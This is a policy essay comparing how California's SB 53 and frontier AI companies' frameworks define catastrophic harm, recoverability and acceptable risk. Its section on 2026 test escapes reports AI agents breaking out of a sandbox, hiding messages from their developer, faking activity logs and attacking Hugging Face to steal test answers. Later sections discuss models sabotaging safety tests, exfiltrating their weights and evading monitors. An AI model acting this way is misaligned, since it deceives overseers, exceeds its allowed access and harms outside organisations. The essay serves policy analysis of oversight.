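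The evidence that the figure affects what companies study is weaker. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI gave biological tests priority over chemical ones because biological weapons could do more harm. That makes sense when severe harm means thousands of casualties, which few chemical attacks would cause. OpenAI kept the same priority, for the same reason, in the document that set the threshold at 50 deaths, even though many more chemical attacks would meet that threshold and chemical tests might therefore matter more. A company with limited staff may still be right to study the deadliest weapons first.

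So the argument that any round number will do works for small differences, such as 50 against 60, but not for the fortyfold gap between California's figure and OpenAI's own. A stated reason would also help anyone who later wanted to change the number. If California's legislators had said that they chose 50 because a larger incident would overwhelm local emergency services, a later legislature could check whether that was true and adjust the figure. But the committee's account of the change gives no argument for 50, so a senator who now proposed 20 or 200 would have nothing to rebut.

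## Which harms the definitions count and which they miss

Other words in the definitions often decide whether a real disaster counts, though the casualty figures get most of the attention. Each test below assumes that a frontier model materially contributed to the disaster. The tests use California's thresholds, which New York shares (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses), and OpenAI's from 2025, again read as 2,000 casualties or $200 billion in economic damage.

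| Event | California's law | OpenAI's 2025 definition | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya malware, 2017 | Only if the model ran the attack unsupervised | No | "No meaningful human oversight" |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | No | No | The list of conduct (California), the size of the loss (OpenAI) |
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | Probably | Probably not | "Serious injury", "grave injury" |
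| 11 September attacks, 2001 | No | Yes | The list of weapons |
| A pandemic like COVID-19 | Yes, if someone made the pathogen as a weapon | Yes | "Weapon" |
| Los Angeles fires, 2025 | Yes, if a model acting alone caused them | No | "Hundreds of billions" |
| Escapes of AI agents, 2026 | No | No | No large-scale harm |

### Two computer failures

NotPetya spread in 2017 from the servers of a small Ukrainian software firm to some of the world's largest companies. A tally on the magazine platform Zinio lists losses of $870 million for the drug company Merck and $1.4 billion for five other large victims combined, along with a White House estimate of $10 billion in total. That August, Fortune (2017) reported an early estimate of $850 million in economic costs from Cyence, a firm that helps insurers measure cyber risk. By that early estimate, NotPetya would have fallen short of California's threshold.

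Only part of the $10 billion was property damage. The shipping company Maersk had to spend up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of PCs and servers, according to Fortune (2018), and ruined computers clearly count. CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M* reports that another company's loss consisted of $135 million in lost sales and $175 million in additional costs. Lost sales are not property damage, and some of the additional costs may not be either. But if the White House was right about the total, property damage needed to make up only a little over a tenth of it for NotPetya to pass California's test. It very probably did, since destroyed data can count too.

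OpenAI's definition refers to economic damage, so it counts lost sales and losses further down the supply chain. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, found that the disruption spread from the companies NotPetya hit to their customers and amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Multiplying the whole $10 billion by four almost certainly overstates the damage, but even that gives $40 billion, a fifth of $200 billion. Crosignani and colleagues call NotPetya the most damaging cyberattack in history, so no past cyberattack has come close to OpenAI's threshold.

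Under California's definition, whether NotPetya counted would depend on who was in charge. The British and American governments blamed Russia for the attack. If Russian officers had asked a model to write the code and then released it themselves, the attack would fall outside the definition, whether it cost $10 billion or $100 billion, because people would have directed it. It would qualify if a model had planned and released the malware unsupervised. NotPetya spread by itself once it was loose, but that alone would not make it qualify, because the statute refers to the model's conduct and by then the malware was doing the spreading.

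The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was an accident in which a faulty update from the security company crashed millions of Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Common estimates put the losses in the billions of dollars. If a model had written and shipped that update without human review, it would have made a serious mistake, but it would not have committed a cyberattack or other crime, or evaded anyone's control. California's definition therefore would not cover the outage, however large the loss. There was also little property damage to count, because most of the affected machines worked again once someone had removed the bad file. OpenAI's definition does not list kinds of conduct, but the losses were far too small to meet its threshold.

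### Attacks, a pandemic and a fire

In March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on several Tokyo subway trains, killing about a dozen people, severely injuring around 50 more and leaving nearly 1,000 with temporary vision problems. California's list includes expert help from a model in making sarin, and a coordinated release on one morning is presumably a single incident. Counting only deaths and severe injuries, the attack caused a little over 60 casualties, which narrowly meets California's threshold. The total would have fallen below it if doctors had graded 15 of those injuries as moderate. The attack easily meets the threshold if temporary loss of vision counts as a serious injury, but even then it falls short of the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition.

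The deadliest terrorist attack in history, on 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people, which is enough to meet OpenAI's definition. California's law would not count it even if the hijackers had used a model to plan it, because an airliner is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and the hijackers directed the operation themselves. The legislators presumably listed the dangers they thought frontier models would change most, and planning a hijacking is not an obvious one. Meeting OpenAI's definition would also have little practical effect, since OpenAI does not track models' ability to help with conventional attacks.

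A pandemic that killed millions would exceed California's casualty figure many thousands of times over and OpenAI's at least a thousand times over. It would also meet the single-incident condition, because one release can cause deaths in every country over several years. Whether California's definition applies depends on the word "weapon". The definition covers a case in which a model helped terrorists build the virus. If the model gave the same help to a legitimate laboratory and the virus leaked, the definition would not apply on a literal reading, because nobody created or released a weapon.

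For scale, the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 killed at least 30 people, destroyed more than 16,000 structures and did between $28 billion and $53.8 billion in property damage, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. If a model acting alone had started them by attacking the electricity grid, the property damage would have met California's threshold at least 28 times over. Even the highest estimate would have fallen $146 billion short of the economic damage threshold in OpenAI's definition.

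### The agents that left their test environments

The incidents of summer 2026 did far less damage than this, but they tested California's reporting rules within a year of the law taking effect.

OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet during an internal cybersecurity test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that they then left secret messages for one another on a message board and faked parts of their own activity logs. It says about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

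After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a model had broken into an outside organisation, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests. Older models carried on even after finding evidence that they were on the open internet, while the newest one stopped.

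California's law requires a developer to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. None of these three applied because nobody was hurt.

The fourth requires no injury. The text that CounselStack reproduces covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's agents seem to meet most of these conditions, because they faked logs during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. But the last condition still depends on the severity threshold, since the deception has to show a greater risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.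 One could reasonably argue that agents able to hide from their developer and attack another company in large numbers do show this. However, at a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

Anthropic had a stronger case for not reporting. Its models thought they were doing the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own. The fourth category applies only if a model deceives its developer.

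A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the result, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is fair in general, since the office would learn little from reports of every stolen password. It is less persuasive here, because a developer losing control of its own models is close to the law's main subject.

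Senator Wiener's vetoed bill, SB 1047, defined critical harm as starting at $500 million in damage or mass casualties, a threshold the hack was very unlikely to meet. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the hack, and it may have done so through other provisions, such as mandatory outside audits.

OpenAI has since asked California for a stricter rule, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The rule would cover models still in training or testing, and make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposed trigger depends on what a model does, with no minimum number of victims. It would presumably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's incidents too if the models reached confidential data. It might miss a model that broke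 into a company and only deleted files, as NotPetya did, or one that subverted its own developer's systems and went no further.

### Losses that are neither casualties nor property

A model could also do great damage without killing anyone or destroying anything. If trading agents set off a panic that took $1 trillion off the value of American shares, California's law would count none of the loss, because it excludes lost equity value. Bonds are not equity, but calling a fall in their price "loss of property" would be a stretch, since the owners still have their bonds. A model that stole $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency on its own in one incident, however, would meet the definition. OpenAI's phrase "economic damage" could include a market crash, but it is unclear whether the phrase covers a fall in share prices that reverses within a week.

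Neither definition counts the loss of political freedoms, because a government can use a model to silence its critics with few deaths and no property damage. The California State Assembly analysis of September 2025 warns that people who control powerful AI systems may use them to suppress dissent, and calls the possible implications for democracy and human rights "profound". Yet the definition in the same document omits these harms and exempts lawful activity of the federal government.

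### Many small harms

Some harms are large only in total. If a widely used model's bad medical advice led to 2,000 deaths in a year, each in a different home, no single incident would have killed more than one person, so the California definition would not apply. Bad advice also isn't on its list of conduct. Fraud is on the list, but if an unsupervised model cheated 100,000 people out of $20,000 each, the meaning of "single incident", which the definition doesn't specify, would again be in dispute.

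OpenAI's definition has no such condition, so the 2,000 deaths would just reach its threshold for deaths. They would still be unlikely to lead to safeguards under its Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI tracks a capability only if older tools could not produce the outcome in the same way, and people found bad medical advice online long before chatbots.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a more general reason to worry about small harms. It describes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In a decisive catastrophe, one abrupt event causes this outcome, such as a superintelligent system taking over the resources people need to survive. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until a further shock, perhaps a modest one, causes a collapse.

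The argument depends on how the disruptions interact. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 in which fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to fix. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, causing a blackout that a healthier society might have got through. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

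Kasirzadeh's distinction predates SB 53 but is easy to apply to it. The attack on the grids could qualify as a single incident if a model carried it out unsupervised, but the years of damage that made the attack fatal would not. A developer that followed the statutory definition carefully would therefore study the attack and could ignore its own part in the earlier damage. Even the attack might fall below the threshold if it was modest.

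One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. This makes a global crisis more plausible, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible. Another objection is that nobody can track or predict so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. That is a reasonable answer about research priorities, but it leaves a large gap for a statute, because Kasirzadeh does not try to locate the critical thresholds and a company cannot comply with an unknown limit.

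Kasirzadeh proposes giving most of this work to public bodies. Regulators in each sector would watch for accumulating damage and share what they found, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system, while a central authority oversaw the most advanced AI. A single-incident definition could still suit the central authority's rules. It would be a mistake only if legislators assumed it also covered catastrophes that build up gradually.

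### One cause among many

Most disasters have several causes. Someone poisoning a city's water might get one step from a model, another from a textbook and a third from another developer's model, and then succeed because a door at the waterworks was unlocked. California's phrase "materially contribute" handles this fairly well. Gluck describes it as a broad standard, and both models could meet it. Under a stricter rule that the harm must have been impossible without the model, as in Anthropic's first policy, neither model would count if either could have supplied the missing step.

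The phrase "materially contribute" is less clear when a model only makes an attack worse. If an attacker killed 55 people with a model's help but would have killed 45 without it, the statute does not specify whether the model materially contributed to 55 deaths or to ten, and the answer determines whether the attack counts.

The difficulty is greater for accumulated harm. If 100 companies' models each contributed about 1% to a collapse of trust in the news, each contribution might be too small to count as material, even though together they caused the whole collapse. Removing the words "single incident" from the law would therefore not be enough to cover accumulated harm.

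### The case for a narrow definition

Supporters of the narrow wording can argue that it is enforceable. A court can count the injured and value a burnt warehouse, but it would struggle to decide when public trust had fallen too far. A vague duty might also produce vague reports. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks, and warns that even its existing reports could become a formality that hides the important information. But the escapes of 2026 were demonstrated risks, and the law did not require them to be reported.

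Other laws cover much of the diffuse harm. Fraud, discrimination and market manipulation were illegal before frontier models existed, and a case does not require 50 victims. California's Attorney General has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack even though SB 53 did not require a report. But these laws mostly apply after the damage, and they depend on someone finding out what happened. The public knows about the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it and to give outside researchers access, on terms that kept them from examining its safeguards. Members of Congress have demanded key records with little success.

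One reply is that the list of conduct covers dangers before anyone is hurt. This is true of the duty to assess risks, since a developer has to consider whether its model could evade control in a way that leads to a catastrophe, even if the model has never harmed anyone. It is much less true of the duty to report incidents. According to the California State Assembly analysis, one of the changes made to satisfy opponents was to limit some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

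The two duties don't need the same threshold. A high threshold makes sense for deciding which risks deserve a full assessment, since assessments take a lot of resources. The threshold for reporting can be lower, because reporting something that has already happened takes few resources and gathering evidence for later policy is one of the law's main purposes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a guide to implementing the law, concludes that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A rule based on conduct, like the one OpenAI proposed, would help without changing the definition of catastrophic risk.

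### What a sharp cutoff encourages

A developer can influence whether people count 50 victims of an attack or 51. If an attack aided by its model left 49 people dead or seriously injured and four others with injuries that were harder to classify, the developer would have a reason to call those four injuries minor. It might also argue that two releases of gas on the same day were separate incidents.

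The cutoff could also affect safety work. For example, a developer might have to choose between a safeguard that would prevent one attack with 60 casualties and another that would prevent five attacks with 40 casualties each. The second would spare 200 people instead of 60, but only the first would reduce catastrophic risk as California defines it. This conflict is probably uncommon for biological weapons, because the same safeguard tends to stop both small and large attacks. It is more likely for crimes that a model commits by itself, which can be of any size.

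A graded scale would reduce both problems. A law might require a short notice after any death, a full report after ten serious casualties and an outside investigation after 50. A developer with 51 casualties would then gain less by disputing two of them, because it would have to write the full report anyway. The government would also hear about smaller incidents, which are probably more common and could give warning of larger ones. However, companies and regulators would have three thresholds to argue over.

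California already has two grades, but they are inconsistent. A developer must report a single broken arm if its model caused it by escaping control, but probably does not have to report 40 deaths from a nerve agent that its model helped someone make. A common scale of casualties would remove this inconsistency. It would not have made the attack on Hugging Face reportable, because an incident in which nobody is hurt falls below the lowest grade.

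## Whether the thresholds take account of recoverability

None of the harm figures in the company policies or American laws depends on whether the people and institutions harmed could ever recover. Both human extinction and a disease that killed 10,000 people before dying out would exceed OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties. Even a graded scale of casualties would not account for recovery. Some companies consider it elsewhere in the same documents, mostly when deciding which dangers to cover.

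### Recovery, size, speed and reversibility

Recoverability is the extent to which the people, institutions or civilisation harmed can later regain what they lost. It differs from reversibility, which is whether the harm itself can be undone. Death is irreversible, whether one person dies in a car crash or millions die in a plague, but societies have recovered from enormous numbers of deaths. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, and the population returned to roughly its earlier size about two centuries later.

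Size and speed don't settle the matter either, as some invented cases show.

| Event | Deaths at the time | Speed | Can anyone undo it? | Can society recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack stops a country's card payments for a day | Few or none | Minutes | Yes | Yes |
| A pandemic kills 1% of humanity | 80 million | Months | No | Very probably |
| Thieves copy a dangerous model and spread it online | None | Hours | No | Depends on what people do with it |
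| Governments hand their decisions to AI systems that they later cannot remove | Perhaps none | Decades | Only in the early years | Probably not |

Whether a disaster is recoverable also depends on which group has to recover. A disaster can permanently destroy a town but have little effect on the rest of the country. For the worst risks in AI policies, the relevant group is usually a whole society or all of humanity.

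### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for giving recovery special weight comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. With today's population of about eight billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the second would kill another 80 million.

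Parfit's reason is that the survivors of the first war could rebuild, whereas the second would end human history. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so most of that history may still lie ahead. For a utilitarian, the loss would be the happiness of all the people who would have lived. Parfit adds that someone who cares more about science, art or progress towards a just world has a reason to agree, because those would end too.

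The main objection is that people who never exist don't lose anything. On this view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Extinction would be terrible for the eight billion people who died, but not for people who would otherwise have been born. The step from peace to the first war would then be 99 times as bad as the step from that war to extinction.

Parfit explores an awkward consequence of this objection in the same book. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly, and the policy changes the economy so much that different couples meet and different children are born. Three centuries later the waste leaks and kills thousands of people. None of them would have existed under a safer policy, so the careless policy was not worse for any of them, and the objection seems to imply that the government did nothing wrong. Few people accept that. One can still hold the milder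 view that the suffering of future people matters if they exist, but that their never existing isn't bad. Philosophers have not settled the question, and a legislature could not simply assume that Parfit was right.

The harm figures cannot reflect either side of this argument. Both wars exceed OpenAI's casualty threshold by a factor of about four million. Measured by deaths, extinction is only 1% worse than the war that leaves survivors. Money is no better a measure, because a disease that killed everyone might leave every building standing. Even OpenAI's 2023 definition, which mentioned existential risk, put it in the same class as a large economic loss.

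### An event with 5,000 deaths and an event with none

One can reject Parfit's view and still think that casualty figures miss something. Suppose Event A is a chemical attack that kills 5,000 people, after which the city buries its dead and recovers. In Event B, a model secretly corrupts the safety tests for its successor. Nobody dies that day, but the chance of human extinction rises by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. The expected loss from Event B is:

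0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 lives

That is 160 times the death toll of Event A, counting only people alive today. Someone who accepts expected deaths as a measure should think Event B much worse, even if they give no weight to future generations. Including future people would widen the gap.

Event A meets both California's casualty threshold and OpenAI's, but Event B meets neither on the day it happens, so a rule based on the number of victims of an incident would not cover it. A rule about future risks might, since extinction would kill more than 50 people. But the developer would have to identify how the corrupted tests could lead to extinction and decide that a one in 10,000 chance was a material risk. Even then, the law would put extinction in the same class as an accident with 51 casualties.

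Treating the two events differently makes practical sense because officials can count 5,000 deaths, but nobody can measure a change of one in 10,000 in the chance of extinction. That figure would be someone's judgement, and another expert might say one in a million or one in ten million. One in a million would still mean 8,000 expected deaths, more than in Event A, while one in ten million would mean 800. Since even a very small guess can produce an alarming result when multiplied by eight billion, the multiplication shouldn't decide everything, but that is a poor reason to leave Event B out altogether.

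### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026) has an explicit test that comes close to recoverability. Meta includes an outcome only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and at least one scenario along it that it can simulate.
- **Catastrophic:** The effects would be large-scale, devastating and "potentially irreversible".
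- **Net new:** Existing tools, without general-purpose AI, could not produce the outcome as described, for example at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** Once the outcome occurs, people feel its catastrophic effects at once, or those effects are bound to follow because nobody has a workable remedy.

Meta (2025) had already used these four headings in the first version of its framework. Two months later, OpenAI published five criteria, the last of which is almost identical to Meta's. OpenAI's May 2026 document for regulators says that the Preparedness Framework, which contains these criteria, is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but the document's own definition of systemic risk has no such test (OpenAI, 2026).

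The last criterion does not require a harm to be unrecoverable. Because it uses the word "or", a harm fails the criterion only if the harm is both slow and remediable. Event A meets the criterion because its victims die at once, even though the city recovers.

"Irremediable" also seems to mean something narrower than unrecoverable. Both companies describe harm that is inevitable once the outcome has occurred, which suggests harm that nobody can stop. A pandemic with no vaccine or treatment might fit that description, but society could still recover after it ended.

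The Frontier Model Forum lists "velocity and irreversibility" together among the features of risks that belong in these frameworks, explaining that such risks usually give developers too little warning to react. Whether the harm is an explosion or an unstoppable disease, a safeguard that a developer adds afterwards comes too late. This criterion is a sensible way to decide which risks need precautions before release, but it mainly tests how much time there is to respond and gives no extra weight to a harm that lasts forever.

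An irremediable harm must still meet OpenAI's other four criteria, including the severity threshold. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because it considers the risk "potentially irremediable", since research could speed up too fast for anyone to follow. Faster research does not itself kill anyone, so to qualify, self-improvement must also have a plausible path to severe harm.

Meta comes closest to a real test of recoverability in its definition of loss of control, a risk area that the 2025 version of its policy did not include. It defines this as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world, and "cannot feasibly regain" that ability. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. Meta explains that many of the possible harms, and their timing, are hard to foresee, but it assumes that a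 catastrophe would eventually follow.

In practice, Meta watches for two earlier failures: losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it in use. A company could often repair either failure. For example, if its research produced new capabilities faster than its staff could test them, it could pause the research and build better tests. Meta therefore includes problems that might develop slowly and could still be fixed, presumably because they might become impossible to fix later.

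The same framework covers large-scale scams, including those in which a fraudster spends weeks gaining a victim's trust. The losses accumulate one victim at a time, and banks can sometimes recover the money. Meta may reason that each victim feels the loss immediately. Either way, it applies its last criterion more broadly than the wording suggests.

### Slow harms that someone could still stop

Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will not meet its criteria, for example because they unfold gradually or are partly remediable. It calls these harms serious and leaves them to safety and integrity processes outside the framework.

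There is a reasonable case for leaving slow harms out of the thresholds. The strongest measure in a frontier safety framework is to hold back a model, and a test before release can't show what ten years of use will do to a country's newspapers or courts. If a harm builds up slowly, the developer can change the model and legislators can pass laws. OpenAI used a similar argument when it removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, saying that many of the challenges need solutions at the level of society. It also said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria, but it didn't specify which one, so slowness may not have been the problem.

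But people often fail to use a feasible remedy. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, and there were other ways to stop engines knocking. The last country to sell leaded petrol for ordinary cars stopped in 2021. On a literal reading of the criterion, lead poisoning would never have qualified, because it was slow and remediable throughout that time.

A harm that can be remedied at first can also become irremediable. For example, a government might hand another tenth of its decisions to AI systems each year, and after seven years too few officials might remember how to do the work themselves. In the second year the harm is slow and remediable, so a company could leave it out of its framework. By the eighth year it is irremediable and qualifies for inclusion, but by then a safeguard could do little to prevent it.

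Meta could answer that the criterion applies to the final outcome. Permanent dependence on AI is irremediable once it happens, so the risk would qualify from the first year. This reading is probably better, and it fits Meta's treatment of loss of control. But it is hard to reconcile with Meta's use of gradual harms as an example of what the framework leaves out, and a company that wanted to avoid the subject could cite that example.

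Whether a gradual harm is irremediable might also depend on how the developer releases the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it after noticing a slow harm, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), other people have copies and nobody can recall them all. Meta, which has published the weights of many models, already considers the method of release when it tests them. It could do the same when it decides which harms to include.

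Meta's criterion seems to exclude some harms that it should include, because it depends only on whether a remedy is feasible. Leaving out a slow harm is reasonable when someone else is responsible for watching for it, and has the power and enough time to stop it.

### Irreversible sabotage

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models is the closest these policies come to a rule for Event B. It covers sabotage that "irreversibly and substantially" raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic says it applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and deceive people. Anthropic expects this to describe models inside AI companies first, because they could influence how their successors are trained and tested, and later perhaps models in governments.

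Anthropic adds that "irreversible" sabotage would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. In Event B, staff who discovered the corrupted tests could throw out the results and test the successor again. This definition makes the threshold much easier to work with, because a company can study whether its monitoring catches sabotage but can't test how an event would affect the future of civilisation. The definition doesn't fit every case, though, because if a model copied itself to servers in another country, staff might find out the next morning and still be unable to get it back.

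"Substantially" is harder to interpret. An increase of 0.01 percentage points would double a risk that started at 0.01%, but would hardly change one that started at 10%. Anthropic does not specify whether it means a relative or an absolute increase, so it's unclear whether Event B would count.

Whether harm is reversible also affects how much evidence of safety a company needs. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the argument about reversible threats. A misaligned model would probably attempt sabotage several times, often where Anthropic monitors its models. The company would probably detect at least one attempt and could then limit the damage.

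That argument relies on having more than one chance. Suppose monitoring has a 50% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. After ten attempts, the chance that it has caught at least one is 99.9%. If staff can undo the earlier sabotage, catching the model on its sixth attempt may be good enough. If a single success is irreversible, the first attempt already carries a 50% chance of disaster.

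Anthropic therefore needs a different argument for irreversible threats inside the company. The post reports that Anthropic focuses on two routes, a model escaping with its own weights and a model running a hidden copy of itself within the company, and argues that it would probably stop either one before it caused harm. Anthropic gives reversible and irreversible threats the same rating, that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated". "Likely" may be reassuring for corrupted code that engineers can repair, but for an escape that nobody can undo, a reader would want to know whether it meant 70% or 99.9%. According to the post, Anthropic's attempt to formalise the risks is welcome, but many of the arguments are hand-wavy.

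An earlier assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), also judged the company's models by whether their actions might contribute substantially to later catastrophes. METR reviewed the report, so outsiders can evidently examine a judgement about this type of harm even when there are no casualties to count. But the report has the same weakness, because it describes the risk in words, as "very low, but not fully negligible", rather than as a number.

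The sabotage threshold also constrains Anthropic less than it appears to. The company recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' capabilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its reports. It expects to meet the recommendation but does not guarantee this.

### Three ways to include recoverability

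A policy could include only harms that are hard to recover from, multiply the severity of such harms, or set a separate, stricter limit for them. Meta and OpenAI use a version of the first approach. The EU's code of practice lists difficulty of reversal among the characteristics of systemic risks but gives it no weight, so it has no multiplier. Anthropic's sabotage threshold resembles a separate limit, though it is not numerical.

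The multiplier of ten and the limit of one in a million in this table are only illustrations.

| Method | Event A: 5,000 deaths, then recovery | Event B: no deaths, extinction risk up by 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty figure alone | Counts | Does not count |
| Condition requiring a harm to be unrecoverable | Does not count | Counts |
| Condition as Meta words it | Counts, because the deaths are immediate | Counts if it also meets the other criteria |
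| Multiplier of ten for unrecoverable harm, applied to deaths at the time | 5,000 | 0 |
| The same multiplier, applied to expected deaths | 5,000 | 8 million |
| Separate limit of 1 in a million on added extinction risk | Ordinary limits apply | 100 times over the limit |

A recoverability condition is simple to apply and keeps a small team from taking on too much. Using it means assuming that harms divide neatly into recoverable and unrecoverable ones, and that someone else will deal with whatever the policy leaves out. A strict version would exclude Event A, and hardly anyone would want a catastrophe policy to ignore 5,000 deaths. Meta's wording avoids this by including immediate harms. But the condition only determines which harms the policy covers, so a company may still treat a disaster that lasts a year the same as a permanent one.

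A multiplier allows for degrees of recoverability. If a radiological attack killed 300 people and made a city centre unusable for 50 years, a policy might multiply the deaths by ten and treat the attack like one that killed 3,000. The number is hard to choose. Parfit thought that the step from a war that kills 99% of people to extinction was much worse than the step from peace to that war. Anyone who agrees needs a multiplier for extinction of at least about two. At two, extinction counts as 16 billion deaths, so the step from the war to extinction adds 8.08 billion, slightly more than the 7.92 billion added by the step from peace to the war. Making the step to extinction ten times as bad takes a multiplier of about 11. Someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing would set the multiplier at one. A regulator would have to take a side in this dispute or choose a number arbitrarily.

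Multiplying also fails when nobody has died yet, because any multiple of zero is zero. It can account for Event B only if the company first estimates expected deaths, which involves guesswork. And whatever the multiplier, a large enough benefit can outweigh a risk of extinction. Suppose the model behind Event B would also save a million lives through better medicine. Those lives would outweigh the expected loss of 800,000 with a multiplier of one but not with a multiplier of two, so a decision about humanity's survival would depend on which multiplier someone had chosen.

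A separate limit avoids that trade. A developer might accept a one in 10,000 chance a year of an event like A, but allow itself to add no more than one in a million to the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control, whatever the benefits. This assumes that such outcomes differ in kind from ordinary disasters and that people can recognise them in advance. It is hardest to apply where recovery is uncertain. Nobody knows whether the 80 million survivors of Parfit's first war would rebuild, but a separate limit would have to put that war on one side of the line or the other. (Some industries set limits that tighten as the death toll rises. Applied to deaths at the time of an event, a limit like that would still miss Event B.)

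No test can show that a model adds less than one in a million to the risk of extinction, so a company that took the limit literally might never release anything, and a less careful one might just claim that it had complied. The limit could also block a model that made humanity safer overall. If a model added one in 100,000 to the risk through possible sabotage but removed two in 100,000 by helping prevent pandemics, it would still break the limit. Letting the developer subtract the benefit would fix this case, but it would also bring back the trade-off the limit was meant to rule out.

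Even so, a separate limit looks like the best of these methods for the few kinds of outcome from which humanity could not recover. It can cover Event B before anyone has died, and it does not require deciding how many ordinary deaths would be as bad as extinction. Measurement is easier if the limit applies to things a company can observe, an approach Meta and Anthropic have begun to take with monitoring and control. For example, a developer could promise not to let a model work on its successor's safety tests unless monitoring caught at least 999 in 1,000 deliberate sabotage attempts in trials. The trials wouldn't measure the probability of extinction, but an outside reviewer could check whether the developer had kept its promise.

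## How developers say how much risk they accept

To set a limit on risk, whether of extinction or of a chemical attack, a developer must state how much risk it will accept. Most developers do this in words. In 2025 xAI used numbers, but they were test scores, not probabilities of harm.

| Developer | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
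| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Residual risk is within "acceptable levels", with a safety margin |
| Google DeepMind | A safety case shows that the risk is at an acceptable level |
| Meta | Safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| xAI, 2025 | Under 1 in 2 dishonest answers on the MASK test, and answers to under 1 in 20 restricted queries |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Safeguards keep risks below "acceptable levels" |
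| Anthropic, since February 2026 | The company explains whether the benefits justify the risks |

### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI staff first list the ways a model at the High threshold could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and an "efficacy threshold" for it to reach. They then write a report that includes an assessment of the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, can recommend deployment, ask for more testing or find the safeguards insufficient. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

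The efficacy thresholds are the most likely place in this procedure for a number, but a number there would not set a limit on risk. Suppose a filter has to block 99% of requests for help with a pathogen. If ten serious attackers a year each try once, the filter lets one through every ten years on average. If 1,000 try, it lets through ten a year. To calculate the risk from the block rate, OpenAI would have to estimate how many people will try and how many of those who get help will go on to kill anyone. It would then have to decide how many deaths, at what probability, are tolerable, and it has not published that decision as a number.

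So the promise mostly commits OpenAI to a procedure. OpenAI would clearly break its policy if it deployed a High model without assessing the safeguards. But it would still be following the policy if the Safety Advisory Group considered a one in 1,000 yearly chance of severe harm and felt confident that this was small enough.

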